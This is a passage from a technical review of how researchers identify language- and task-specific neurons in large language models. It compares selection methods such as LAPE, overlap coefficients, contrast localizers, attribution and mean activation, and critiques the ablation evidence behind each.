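The fourth neuron in the LAPE example, which is quiet only on English, turns out to have many real counterparts. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds them by comparing the whole range of a neuron's activity in each language, including values below zero. For two languages *k* and *m*, it computes the overlap coefficient:

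overlap = ∫ min( *f*ₖ(*v*), *f*ₘ(*v*) ) d*v*

Here *f*ₖ(*v*) is the density of the neuron's activity at the value *v* on text in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. Suppose a neuron's activity is low on 70% of English tokens, medium on 20% and high on 10%, while the shares for French tokens are 10%, 20% and 70%. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share at each level, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

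The method then splits the languages into two groups to minimize the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If that overlap is at or below a cutoff, about 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group. A neuron that separates English from the other languages is therefore an English neuron, whether its activity on English is higher or lower.

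In three models, 63–72% of the English neurons chosen this way had negative average activity on English. In Llama-3.1-8B, the whole English set averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. These neurons might be better described as responding to languages other than English.

To test the sets, the researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average over the other languages. They also tried setting the activity to zero. The table gives the increase in Llama-3.1-8B's loss on Wikipedia text in the targeted language.

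| Language | Neurons (LAPE / overlap) | LAPE, set to zero | Overlap, set to zero | LAPE, other-language average | Overlap, other-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 / 188 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 619 / 616 | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 / 199 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 871 / 247 | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
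| Chinese | 715 / 27 | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |

A loss increase of 1.47 multiplies perplexity by more than four. Changing the activity of LAPE's English neurons caused no measurable damage, and neither did changing those chosen by a second method based on counting positive activity. The size of the change in activity can't explain the difference, because moving random neurons equally far from their usual activity on English raised the loss by only 0.010.

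But setting these neurons to zero causes almost none of this damage, because they are already near zero on English text. Giving them their activity from other languages inserts a false signal that the text isn't English, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The result shows that these neurons can disrupt the model's processing of English, but not that the model needs any particular activity from them beyond their staying near zero.

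Steering experiments fit this reading. To switch the model from English to another language, the researchers set the English neurons to the activity they show on other languages and activated the new language's neurons. The output was in the intended language 75% of the time when they used the English neurons whose average was negative, compared with 1% when they used LAPE's English set. LAPE's set was better for switching into English, at 97% against 71%.

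For Spanish, replacing the activity of the overlap method's neurons with their other-language average did eleven times as much damage as replacing it with zero. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the choice of replacement matters much less outside English. It is also odd, because the set's average activity on other languages is already close to zero. About a dozen unusual neurons of the 616 may be responsible. Their average on Spanish is negative, and the two replacements could differ a great deal for them.

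The Chinese row has a simpler explanation. The overlap method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, because it assigned most of the others to Chinese and Japanese together. Replacing the activity of the 232 neurons in that joint set raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. There was an earlier sign of this overlap in 2024, when about a quarter of the neurons LAPE found for the two languages were the same.

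The overlap method also works better than LAPE on a neuron's full activation, which is the product of both factors and the value passed to the rest of the network. The full activation is positive on about half the tokens in every language, so counting positive values is nearly useless there. When the researchers chose neurons by the full activation, selectivity (the damage to the targeted languages divided by the damage to the others) fell from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 193.9 for the overlap method.

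A method that Takeshi Kojima and colleagues proposed in 2024 can also find neurons that are less active on text in the target language. It ranks neurons by how well their activity indicates that a text is in that language, then keeps both ends of the ranking, the neurons most active on the language and those least active. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) notes that the method gives no clear rule for how many neurons to take from each end.

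### Larger sets, and school subjects

LAPE did poorly in CRANE, but other corpus statistics may still work under zero ablation. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) used a very simple one. They averaged the absolute value of each neuron's full activation over four corpora (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) and calculated each corpus's share of the total. After setting aside the 0.1% of neurons most active overall, they zeroed the 2% with the largest share for one corpus.

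In three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss on the targeted corpus by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 more than zeroing random neurons did. The average effect on the other corpora was close to zero. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, the increase was 8.58.

These sets are much larger than LAPE's. Two percent of Mistral-7B's neurons is about 9,200 per language, whereas LAPE assigned between 61 and 1,057 to each language in the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. Armstrong and colleagues also measured loss rather than accuracy on a test. Either difference could help explain why their results differ so much from Le and Li's.

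The same procedure found almost no specialization by school subject. Across questions on quantitative, biomedical, humanities and elementary science topics, none of 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity on one subject. Removing a subject's top neurons hurt that subject at most 2.4 times as much as the others, while for languages the ratio was at least 37. Yet a linear probe could tell the subjects apart more than 85% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training produces separate neurons only where the texts use largely separate tokens, as Chinese and English do but biology and physics don't. That would fit Verma and colleagues' finding about scripts, although neither study followed the neurons during training.

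Even here, the corpus labels may not fully describe what the neurons do. Zeroing the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on English math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. The English text came from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese text came from a collection of translations, so some "Spanish" neurons may respond to the kind of text as well as the language.

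### Can language neurons improve a model?

If a model's Vietnamese neurons are responsible for its ability in Vietnamese, activating them might help it do in Vietnamese what it has learned to do in English. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and answering questions about a passage (XQuAD). During the test, the researchers fixed the target language's neurons at values typical of that language.

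When LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.1 were set to their average values, XNLI accuracy went from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On XQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers rose slightly in Hindi but fell from 56% to 10% in Chinese. Training the language neurons didn't help either, and gave much the same results as training random ones.

Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing these neurons raises perplexity without much harm to task performance. That is true of XNLI but not of XQuAD, where zeroing LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.1 cut the share of exactly correct answers from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, 38% to 23% in Hindi and 56% to 33% in Chinese. Some tasks do seem to depend on these neurons, but making them more active wouldn't necessarily improve performance, because something else may be limiting it.

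The steering results have also been hard to repeat in everyday conditions. Tang and colleagues had mostly studied models without instruction tuning. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, used Kojima's selector on four instruction-tuned models and told each model which language to use. In BLOOMZ, activating the Japanese neurons cut wrong-language answers on a set of questions from 72% to 25%, and wrong-language news summaries from 85% to 46%. Across the other 46 combinations of model, task and language, the average improvement was less than one percentage point. Some got worse, including BLOOMZ's Indonesian summaries, where wrong-language output rose from 13% to 34%.

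The intervention usually made words in the requested language more likely, but often not enough to make them the model's top prediction. It also changed the content of the answers. For the Japanese questions, the language changed in only 16% of Llama 3's answers, while similarity in meaning to a reference answer noticeably rose or fell in 37%.

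## Units chosen by contrasting two sets of texts

A contrast localizer uses two sets of texts instead of running text. The sets differ, as far as possible, only in the property being studied, and the localizer keeps the units whose activity differs most between them. Neuroscientists use a contrast localizer to find the brain's language areas. They scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and identify the areas that are more active for the sentences.

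### Sentences and non-words

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the same test on language models with the neuroscientists' own materials. These were 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, such as "momp" and "elibonce". The units were the entries of the residual stream after each layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries has 131,072 of them. For each text, the researchers recorded the size of every unit's activity at the last token, ignoring its sign, and then computed a t-statistic for each unit:

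t = (*m*_S − *m*_N) / √(*s*_S²/*n*_S + *s*_N²/*n*_N)

*m* is the unit's mean activity, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of texts, for sentences (S) and non-words (N). They selected the units with the highest positive values, between 0.125% and 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, three times per model.

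They tested ten models on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader test of language understanding. The table gives the average score on the three for some of the models.

| Model | Intact | Without top 0.125% | Without top 1% | Without random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
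| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Average of all ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowered scores by 28.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for a random 1%. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 84.8% to 51.4%. The chosen units also behaved like the brain's language areas on new materials. They were most active for sentences, less active for scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least active for lists of non-words. Arithmetic and computer code activated them less than ordinary language did.

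This is strong evidence that the contrast finds units the models need, but weaker evidence that these units are specific to language. Sentences and lists of non-words differ in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and how they are split into tokens. Made-up words tend to break into several tokens, and the researchers cut every text off at 12 tokens, so many of the lists probably ended partway through a word. The contrast could therefore select a unit that only tracks whether the current token completes a familiar word.

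The ablations can't settle the matter, because a language model does every task by processing text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the questions, and so fails at any task given in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people.

### The trouble with zero

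Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to zero ablation as evidence because it can cause a distribution shift. If performance drops, a researcher can't tell whether the unit was important or setting it to zero caused the drop by creating that shift.

This objection matters most for outlier units, whose activity is always very large, because a contrast localizer can easily select them. Suppose one unit averages 1.4 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1, while an outlier averages 100 on sentences and 98 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 2. With 240 texts of each kind, the t-statistic is 4.4 for the first unit and 11.0 for the outlier. The outlier is only 2% more active on sentences, but it ranks far higher because that difference is large relative to its standard deviation.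 Zeroing the outlier then removes a value of about 100 that every later layer normally receives.

Using entries of the residual stream as units makes this worse, because setting one to zero deletes what all earlier layers have added there, which is much more than one neuron's contribution. Removing the super weight in Llama-7B, which acts through such an entry, made the model produce gibberish. Mistral-7B failed similarly without its top 1% of language units, continuing "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

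Two results from Gemma-2B fit the outlier explanation. Removing the top 0.125% of units, which is 46 units, lowered the score by 24 points, while removing eight times as many lowered it by only 7 more. In the random control, the average score was 68.9 with 0.5% of the units removed and 60.3 with 1% removed. If two of the three random 1% sets did no more harm than the smaller sets, the third must have lowered the score to about 43, nearly as low as removing the language units did. A random set could do that if it included one indispensable unit.

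None of this proves that outliers caused the damage in all ten models. A direct test would replace each unit's activity with its average, or compare the chosen units with random ones of similar activity.

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network with a different method. They used five tasks that test the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that test its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. For each task and each of five models, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that preserves the model's behaviour when activity from altered inputs replaces the activity on every other connection. Circuits for form and use overlapped little, as expected from the comparison with the brain. But the circuits for different form tasks didn't overlap much with each other either, so no single set of parts handled the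 form of language.

The circuits did resemble each other in what they could do. A circuit found on one form task performed other form tasks better than tasks of use. Redundancy could explain this, because two circuits can do the same job with different parts.

### False beliefs and hard sums

The language contrast at least selected units that mattered, but AlKhamissi and colleagues had much less success with two other localizers borrowed from brain imaging. One targets theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It compares ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. The other compares hard sums with easy ones, and in people it picks out brain areas that are active during many kinds of demanding tasks.

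Removing the top 1% of units from the sums contrast lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics questions, by an average of 3.2 points in ten instruction-tuned models. Removing random units lowered it by 1.8 points. On ToMi, a test of reasoning about beliefs, the models averaged 64.9% intact, 60.0% without their theory-of-mind units and 60.1% without random units. The last two scores are so close largely because of Qwen2.5-3B, in which removing random units happened to do far more damage. Even when that model is excluded, removing theory-of-mind units lowers average accuracy by less than two points more than removing random units does.

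The researchers concluded that a few of the models have specialized units for these abilities. Two of the researchers then joined a larger study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Jamaa and colleagues removed the top 1% of units from each contrast and compared the damage with that from removing 15 random sets of units or the least active 1%. They tested the models on three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics, two of which included pictures.

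Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing units chosen with the sums contrast did more damage than removing those chosen with the theory-of-mind contrast.

Setting a unit to zero changes almost nothing if the unit is already near zero, so the result for the least active units means that at least some of them must have been active on the MATH questions. They may have been inactive only on the localizer's simple sums, or "least active" may include units with large negative values. In either case, they work poorly as a control group of units that do nothing.

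There were also too few stimuli. With ten stories on each side, even if no unit responded to beliefs, about 1% of units would have a t-statistic above 2.55 by chance. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,310 units, as many as the selector keeps. The sums contrast had 100 examples on each side, but adding large numbers is only a small part of what the MATH questions require.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition, modelled on four kinds of brain-imaging experiment that cover false beliefs, hints and indirect requests, economic games, and moral blame. They also added a stricter rule from neuroscience, called a conjunction, which keeps only units that stand out in several contrasts at once. With these changes, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, and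 suggestive evidence that models use some of the same units to interpret what speakers imply. The earlier failure may therefore be due more to the use of ten short stories than to a general problem with contrast localizers.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

A contrast is easier to interpret when the two texts are nearly identical. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence pairs from BLiMP that differ in one point of grammar, such as "these books" and "these book". BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon in each of seven models, the researchers used 500 pairs to choose the top 1% of residual-stream units and the other 500 to test the model with those units removed.

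The selection was very stable. Lists made from two separate halves of a phenomenon's pairs shared between 63% and 95% of their units, while two random lists would share 1%. But a list's stability was a poor predictor of how much damage removing its units did. Across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between the two was 0.16, not significantly different from zero.

To check for outliers, the researchers split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and ran the localizer on them. The resulting lists shared only 1.03% of their units. The researchers argue that outliers with unusually large activity would have appeared in both halves of this control. The check is weaker than they suggest because the t-statistic divides by a unit's variability, so when the two groups don't really differ, an outlier is no more likely than any other unit to score high. On real pairs, a small but consistent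 difference would still put an outlier near the top.

The main finding is that different kinds of agreement, where one word has to match another, share units. Lists for different subject–verb agreement phenomena shared 40% of their units on average. Each of the three kinds of agreement in BLiMP shared 15–23% of its units with the other two kinds, but only 6–8% with the rest of the grammar. The pattern partly held in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages in one model, languages with similar grammar shared more of their units for subject–verb agreement.

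Still, some of the sharing may have little to do with agreement. In another control, the researchers swapped a noun or verb for one of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but broke no rule of grammar. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, more than the units for other grammatical phenomena did. Swapping a word and breaking agreement both put an unexpected word in an otherwise normal sentence, and some of the units may respond to that.

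### How many units, and what replaces them

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations with different numbers of units and a different replacement value. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Units removed | Replacement | Chosen units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
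| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

How much the chosen units appear to matter depends on how many are ablated. Ablating them did five times as much damage as ablating random units when the set was 0.5% of units, but only 1.2 times as much at 5%. Enlarging the set from 0.5% to 5% increased the damage by 9.8 points for the chosen units and 11.8 points for the random ones, so the units added from further down the ranking did no more harm than units chosen at random. This suggests that the units the localizer identifies correctly are near the top of its ranking, although the added units may also have done less damage because the model had already lost accuracy.

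Larger random sets are also a harsher control because they are more likely to include units that every task needs. If a model has 20 such units, a random 0.5% of all units has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a random 5% has a 64% chance. At 5%, the comparison depends less on grammar than on how much of the model can be removed before it stops working.

The last row barely tests the objection about zero, because the researchers replaced every unit they removed with a single average over all units in all layers, rather than with that unit's own average. In five of the seven models this number was almost exactly zero, so the two ablations were practically the same, and the damage to different phenomena correlated at 0.99 or higher. An outlier that is always near 100 would lose its normal value under either method.

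The single average explains why random units looked so much more harmful. If little changed in those five models, the rise from 1.68 to 5.82 must come mostly from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, at about 14 points each. GPT-2 XL's average is often well away from zero, so the ablation set a random 1% of its units to a value that many of them may never have. The smaller gap in the last row therefore doesn't show that the chosen units were unimportant.

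Averaging over models obscures large differences, just as averaging over units does. Replacing the top 1% of units with zeros lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and Mistral's by 12.7, but DeepSeek's by only 0.8. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss falls from 7.6 points to 3.9.

### Modules found by attribution

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied the same question about specialization but selected neurons differently. They took 46 tasks from four domains that the human brain handles in separate networks: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers ranked neurons by attribution scores, with the other prompt's activity as the replacement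 value, rather than by how much the neurons' activity differed within a pair. They kept the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters.

They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with its value on the alternative prompt and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

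| Neurons chosen for | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The results were similar with zero and mean ablation, so the choice of replacement value can't explain them. They agree with Li and Subramani's finding that neurons chosen by attribution are much more specific to a task than larger components.

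The first row conflicts with the result from the sentence contrast. Removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units damaged every other ability too, while a model without Han and colleagues' language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept its ability to reason. The choice of contrast probably explains much of the difference. Comparing sentences with non-words selects any units a model needs in order to read, but most of those units are equally active for "the key is" and "the keys are", so comparing these phrases doesn't select them.

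Attribution alone may not explain the results. The studies also differed in their models, the size of the sets and the kind of unit, and zeroing part of the residual stream is a cruder operation than changing an MLP neuron. Some tasks within a domain are also closely related, such as arithmetic in several formats, which makes damage within the domain more likely. Shared vocabulary is a more obvious concern, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

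### English and Chinese in 17 models

To show that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain, neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part hurts the first ability more than the second and damage to another part does the reverse. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested for a double dissociation between English and Chinese in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked MLP neurons by activation times gradient on matched sentences in the two languages, set the top neurons for each language to zero, and measured the loss on new sentences.

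Removing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons hurt performance on English significantly more than on Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed the full double dissociation.

The results look much better on a weaker test that the researchers also ran. They added the two differences together, and the sum was significantly positive in every model. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.8 more than on English. Removing the English neurons also raised the loss on Chinese more, by 4.2, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The sum is still +4.6 (8.8 − 4.2), because a large effect for one language can outweigh the lack of one for the other.

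Wu and colleagues then chose neurons in nine of the models by the difference in their activity between the two languages, which is effectively a contrast localizer. English and Chinese neurons each passed the test in seven of the nine models. This simpler method found English neurons that attribution had mostly missed, so attribution doesn't always give the cleaner separation. But each test used only 12 new sentences per language, so some of the failures under either method may be due to too little data.

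The same audit shows that the method used to select neurons can determine what kind of tuning a researcher finds. Wu and colleagues gave the models the numbers 1 to 40 and looked for neurons tuned to size. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fit the relation between activity and number, none of the top 30 in any model preferred a number in the middle of the range. When they ranked them by the fit of a curve that could also peak in the middle, up to 43% of the top 30 did. Neurons chosen because they best separated one concept from others did so less well on new sentences. In one typical model, the gap between the two conditions was about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new ones.

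## Corpus statistics and causal scores compared in language models

The studies of language neurons used different models, tests and numbers of units, so it is hard to tell which selector is better. A fairer comparison is to run several selectors on the same model, then make the same change to the units each one picks. An early comparison of this kind used neurons that researchers had ranked with probes.

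### What a probe can read

To find the neurons behind a linguistic attribute, such as whether a noun is plural, researchers commonly trained a probe on a model's activity and ranked neurons by their importance to the probe. They then used the same probe to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this confuses a good ranking with a good probe. Suppose probe A is 90% accurate with its own top 50 neurons and 93% accurate with probe B's, while B is 85% accurate with its own and 80% accurate with A's. Both probes are more accurate with B's neurons, so B has the better ranking. A scores higher when each probe uses its own neurons because A is the better classifier.

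Their other objection was that a probe finds information encoded in the activity, whether or not the model uses it. A probe could read the class perfectly from unit 1 of the four-unit network, even though that unit has no effect. Antverg and Belinkov therefore compared two existing rankings and a new one of their own, both with probes and by modifying the activity and observing the output. In a workshop version, *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, they report that the information encoded and the information used weren't always the same, and that individual neurons could control BERT's output only to some extent.

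### Removing the rows that rank lowest

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven selectors on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their unit is a row of a weight matrix, which holds the weights that produce one number in a layer's output. An MLP neuron that multiplies two weighted sums has a row for each, and zeroing either row makes the neuron's output zero. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 rows.

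Four of the selectors don't use gradients. One picks rows at random, and one ranks them by the average size of their weights. A third, Wanda, also factors in how large each weight's input usually is. The fourth, mean activation, is a corpus statistic that averages the absolute value of a row's output. Two more selectors, integrated gradients and a form of relevance propagation, are attribution scores, and the last selector averages the ranks from those two. The selectors that need text used 128 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

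For each selector, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on new Wikipedia text. Then they restored those rows and zeroed the highest-ranked ones.

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p(next token) )

A model that spreads its probability evenly over *n* tokens has a perplexity of *n*. The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 or 11 equally likely tokens. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity above 128,000 means its predictions are worse than treating every token as equally likely.

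| Selector | Without lowest 5% | Without lowest 30% | Without highest 5% | Without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 762,000 | 101 | 645,000 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 | 976,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 | 931,000 |
| Relevance propagation | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 97.8 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
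| Average of both ranks | 12.6 | 66.1 | 3,260,000 | 1,540,000 |

Mean activation is good at finding rows that matter. Removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation did about as much damage as removing the top 5% by integrated gradients, and far more than removing random rows. Its main weakness is that it also gives low scores to some rows that matter. Removing the lowest 30% by mean activation raised perplexity to 139,874, compared with 97.8 for integrated gradients.

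Much of attribution's advantage comes from choosing the right layers. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as integrated gradients had. Perplexity was 1,301, far below the 762,000 for rows drawn at random from the whole model. When they used relevance propagation's count for each layer instead, random rows gave 459, lower than the 830 for the rows that method had picked. Relevance propagation therefore chose layers well but did worse than random selection at choosing rows within them.

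Mean activation may fail for a related reason. If typical activity differs between layers, ranking all the rows together mostly compares layers, as happened in the digit networks that Amjad and colleagues studied. Ranking each layer separately would test this.

Even the best selection methods removed much that the model needed. Removing the 30% of units with the lowest integrated-gradients scores reduced average accuracy on eight standard tests from 67.1% to 38.3%, while removing a random 30% reduced it to 31.6%. Selecting units by relevance propagation instead gave 29.2%, slightly worse than random removal, although perplexity was about 900 times lower.

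Selectors are often judged by whether they give similar rankings on different amounts of text, which tests their consistency but not whether they measure the right thing. Mean activation's rankings from 8 and 128 passages had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. A row's average activity is easy to estimate from a little text, but using more text won't help if average activity is the wrong thing to measure.

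Gemma-3-12B was a partial exception. Removing the lowest 10% of its rows by mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. Many of the rows removed by mean activation may never have run, because Gemma 3 has an image encoder that is idle on text. The encoder was probably included in the audit, whose count of 499 layers for this model is nearly twice what the usual seven per block would give. Removing the lowest 20% by mean activation destroyed this model too.

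In another experiment, Eswar and colleagues used both attribution methods to look for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The top 1% sets from the two methods shared only 3–6% of their combined rows, yet removing either set increased refusals. Finding one set that produces an effect therefore doesn't rule out many others that would do the same.

### Could zeroing itself explain the damage?

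Zeroing nearly a third of a model's rows might cause enough distribution shift to break it whichever rows they are. Eswar and colleagues reply that their main measure cancels out any such general shock:

gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

Both tests zero the same number of rows, so the shock should be the same. A random selector's gap is reportedly close to zero or negative.

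The subtraction doesn't work as described because perplexity is exponential in the loss. A shock that adds 5 to the loss multiplies both perplexities by about 148. If the perplexities would have been 20 and 200 without the shock, the gap between them grows from 180 to about 26,700. Subtracting the logarithms would remove the shock, but only if it were equally large for every set of rows, which is unlikely when some rows are much more active than others.

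The random control also gives limited reassurance, because chance alone can produce a larger gap than the selector does. On Gemma-3-12B, one random selection gave a perplexity of 3.16 billion and the other gave 148 million, a gap of −3.01 billion. Relevance propagation's gap on the same model, which is supposed to show that the selector works, was 2.4 million, less than a thousandth as large.

Once a model has collapsed, the size of its perplexity means little. Removing the 30% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows with the highest integrated-gradients scores gave a perplexity of 1.4 million, while removing the top 70% gave 502,000. The gap depends almost entirely on the perplexity of collapsed models, since for integrated gradients it is 1.4 million minus 98.

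Zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows gave a perplexity of 98 in one case and 762,000 in another, so zeroing that many rows doesn't destroy the model by itself. This doesn't explain why removing the rows with the lowest mean activation did so much harm. Zeroing them changes total activity by the smallest amount possible for that number of rows, but even a small change may be large compared with what the next layer normally receives. Replacing each row's output with its average would show whether the model needed the information in those rows or only their usual values.

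### Scores for finding groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores for finding the neuron groups they studied in Llama-3.1-8B. With each score, they took the top five neurons in every layer on about a million prompts and grouped them as before. A group counted as explaining a prompt if it was necessary (a KL of at least 0.7 without it) and sufficient within its layers (a KL of at most 0.2). Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also had to change the prediction substantially.

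| Score | Prompts explained by the first 10,000 groups |
|---|---|
| Activity × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardized activity × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activity × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activity × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups (baseline) | 2.91% |
| Activity × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
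| Activity alone | 2.72% |
| Standardized activity alone | 2.53% |

Groups built from activity alone did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by taking the groups found with the best score and swapping neurons between them within each layer. This is a strong baseline because the neurons had already been selected using a gradient score, so the result doesn't show that choosing neurons by activity is worse than choosing them at random.

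Standardizing each neuron's activity should keep the few neurons that are very active on every prompt from crowding out the rest, yet it gave the lowest figure in the table. This suggests that those neurons are not why activity fails. Gradient scores have an advantage because they estimate a neuron's effect on the prediction, and the tests measure that effect. That seems fair if the aim is to find neurons that affect predictions.

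Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against neurons that other researchers had linked to addition. Those researchers had found the patterns of activity in layer 18 that represent a sum, then chosen the neurons whose output vectors align with them. On 256 prompts for each task, the 40 neurons with the highest average score in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition, 20 of 26 for adding hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would usually include none of the known ones.

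These two very different methods agree well, but not completely. The score's top 40 neurons left out 11 of the 28 addition neurons and included 23 that weren't on the list. Those 23 could be mistakes, neurons that do other work on the same prompts, or addition neurons that the earlier method missed.

### Four statistics from the same counts

Average activity is a crude statistic, and better ones can do well under ablation. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared four that all start from *p*ₖ, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active when the speaker expresses emotion *k*:

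- frequency: *p*ₖ itself
- entropy: LAPE, computed over emotions instead of languages
- mean difference: the distance between *p*ₖ and the neuron's average over all emotions
- margin: the highest *p* minus the second highest, credited only to the emotion with the highest

The researchers zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion in three models that accept speech, then asked the models to pick the speaker's emotion from a list. Each cell gives the percentage-point change in accuracy, first on the targeted emotion and then on the others.

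| Statistic | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean difference | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

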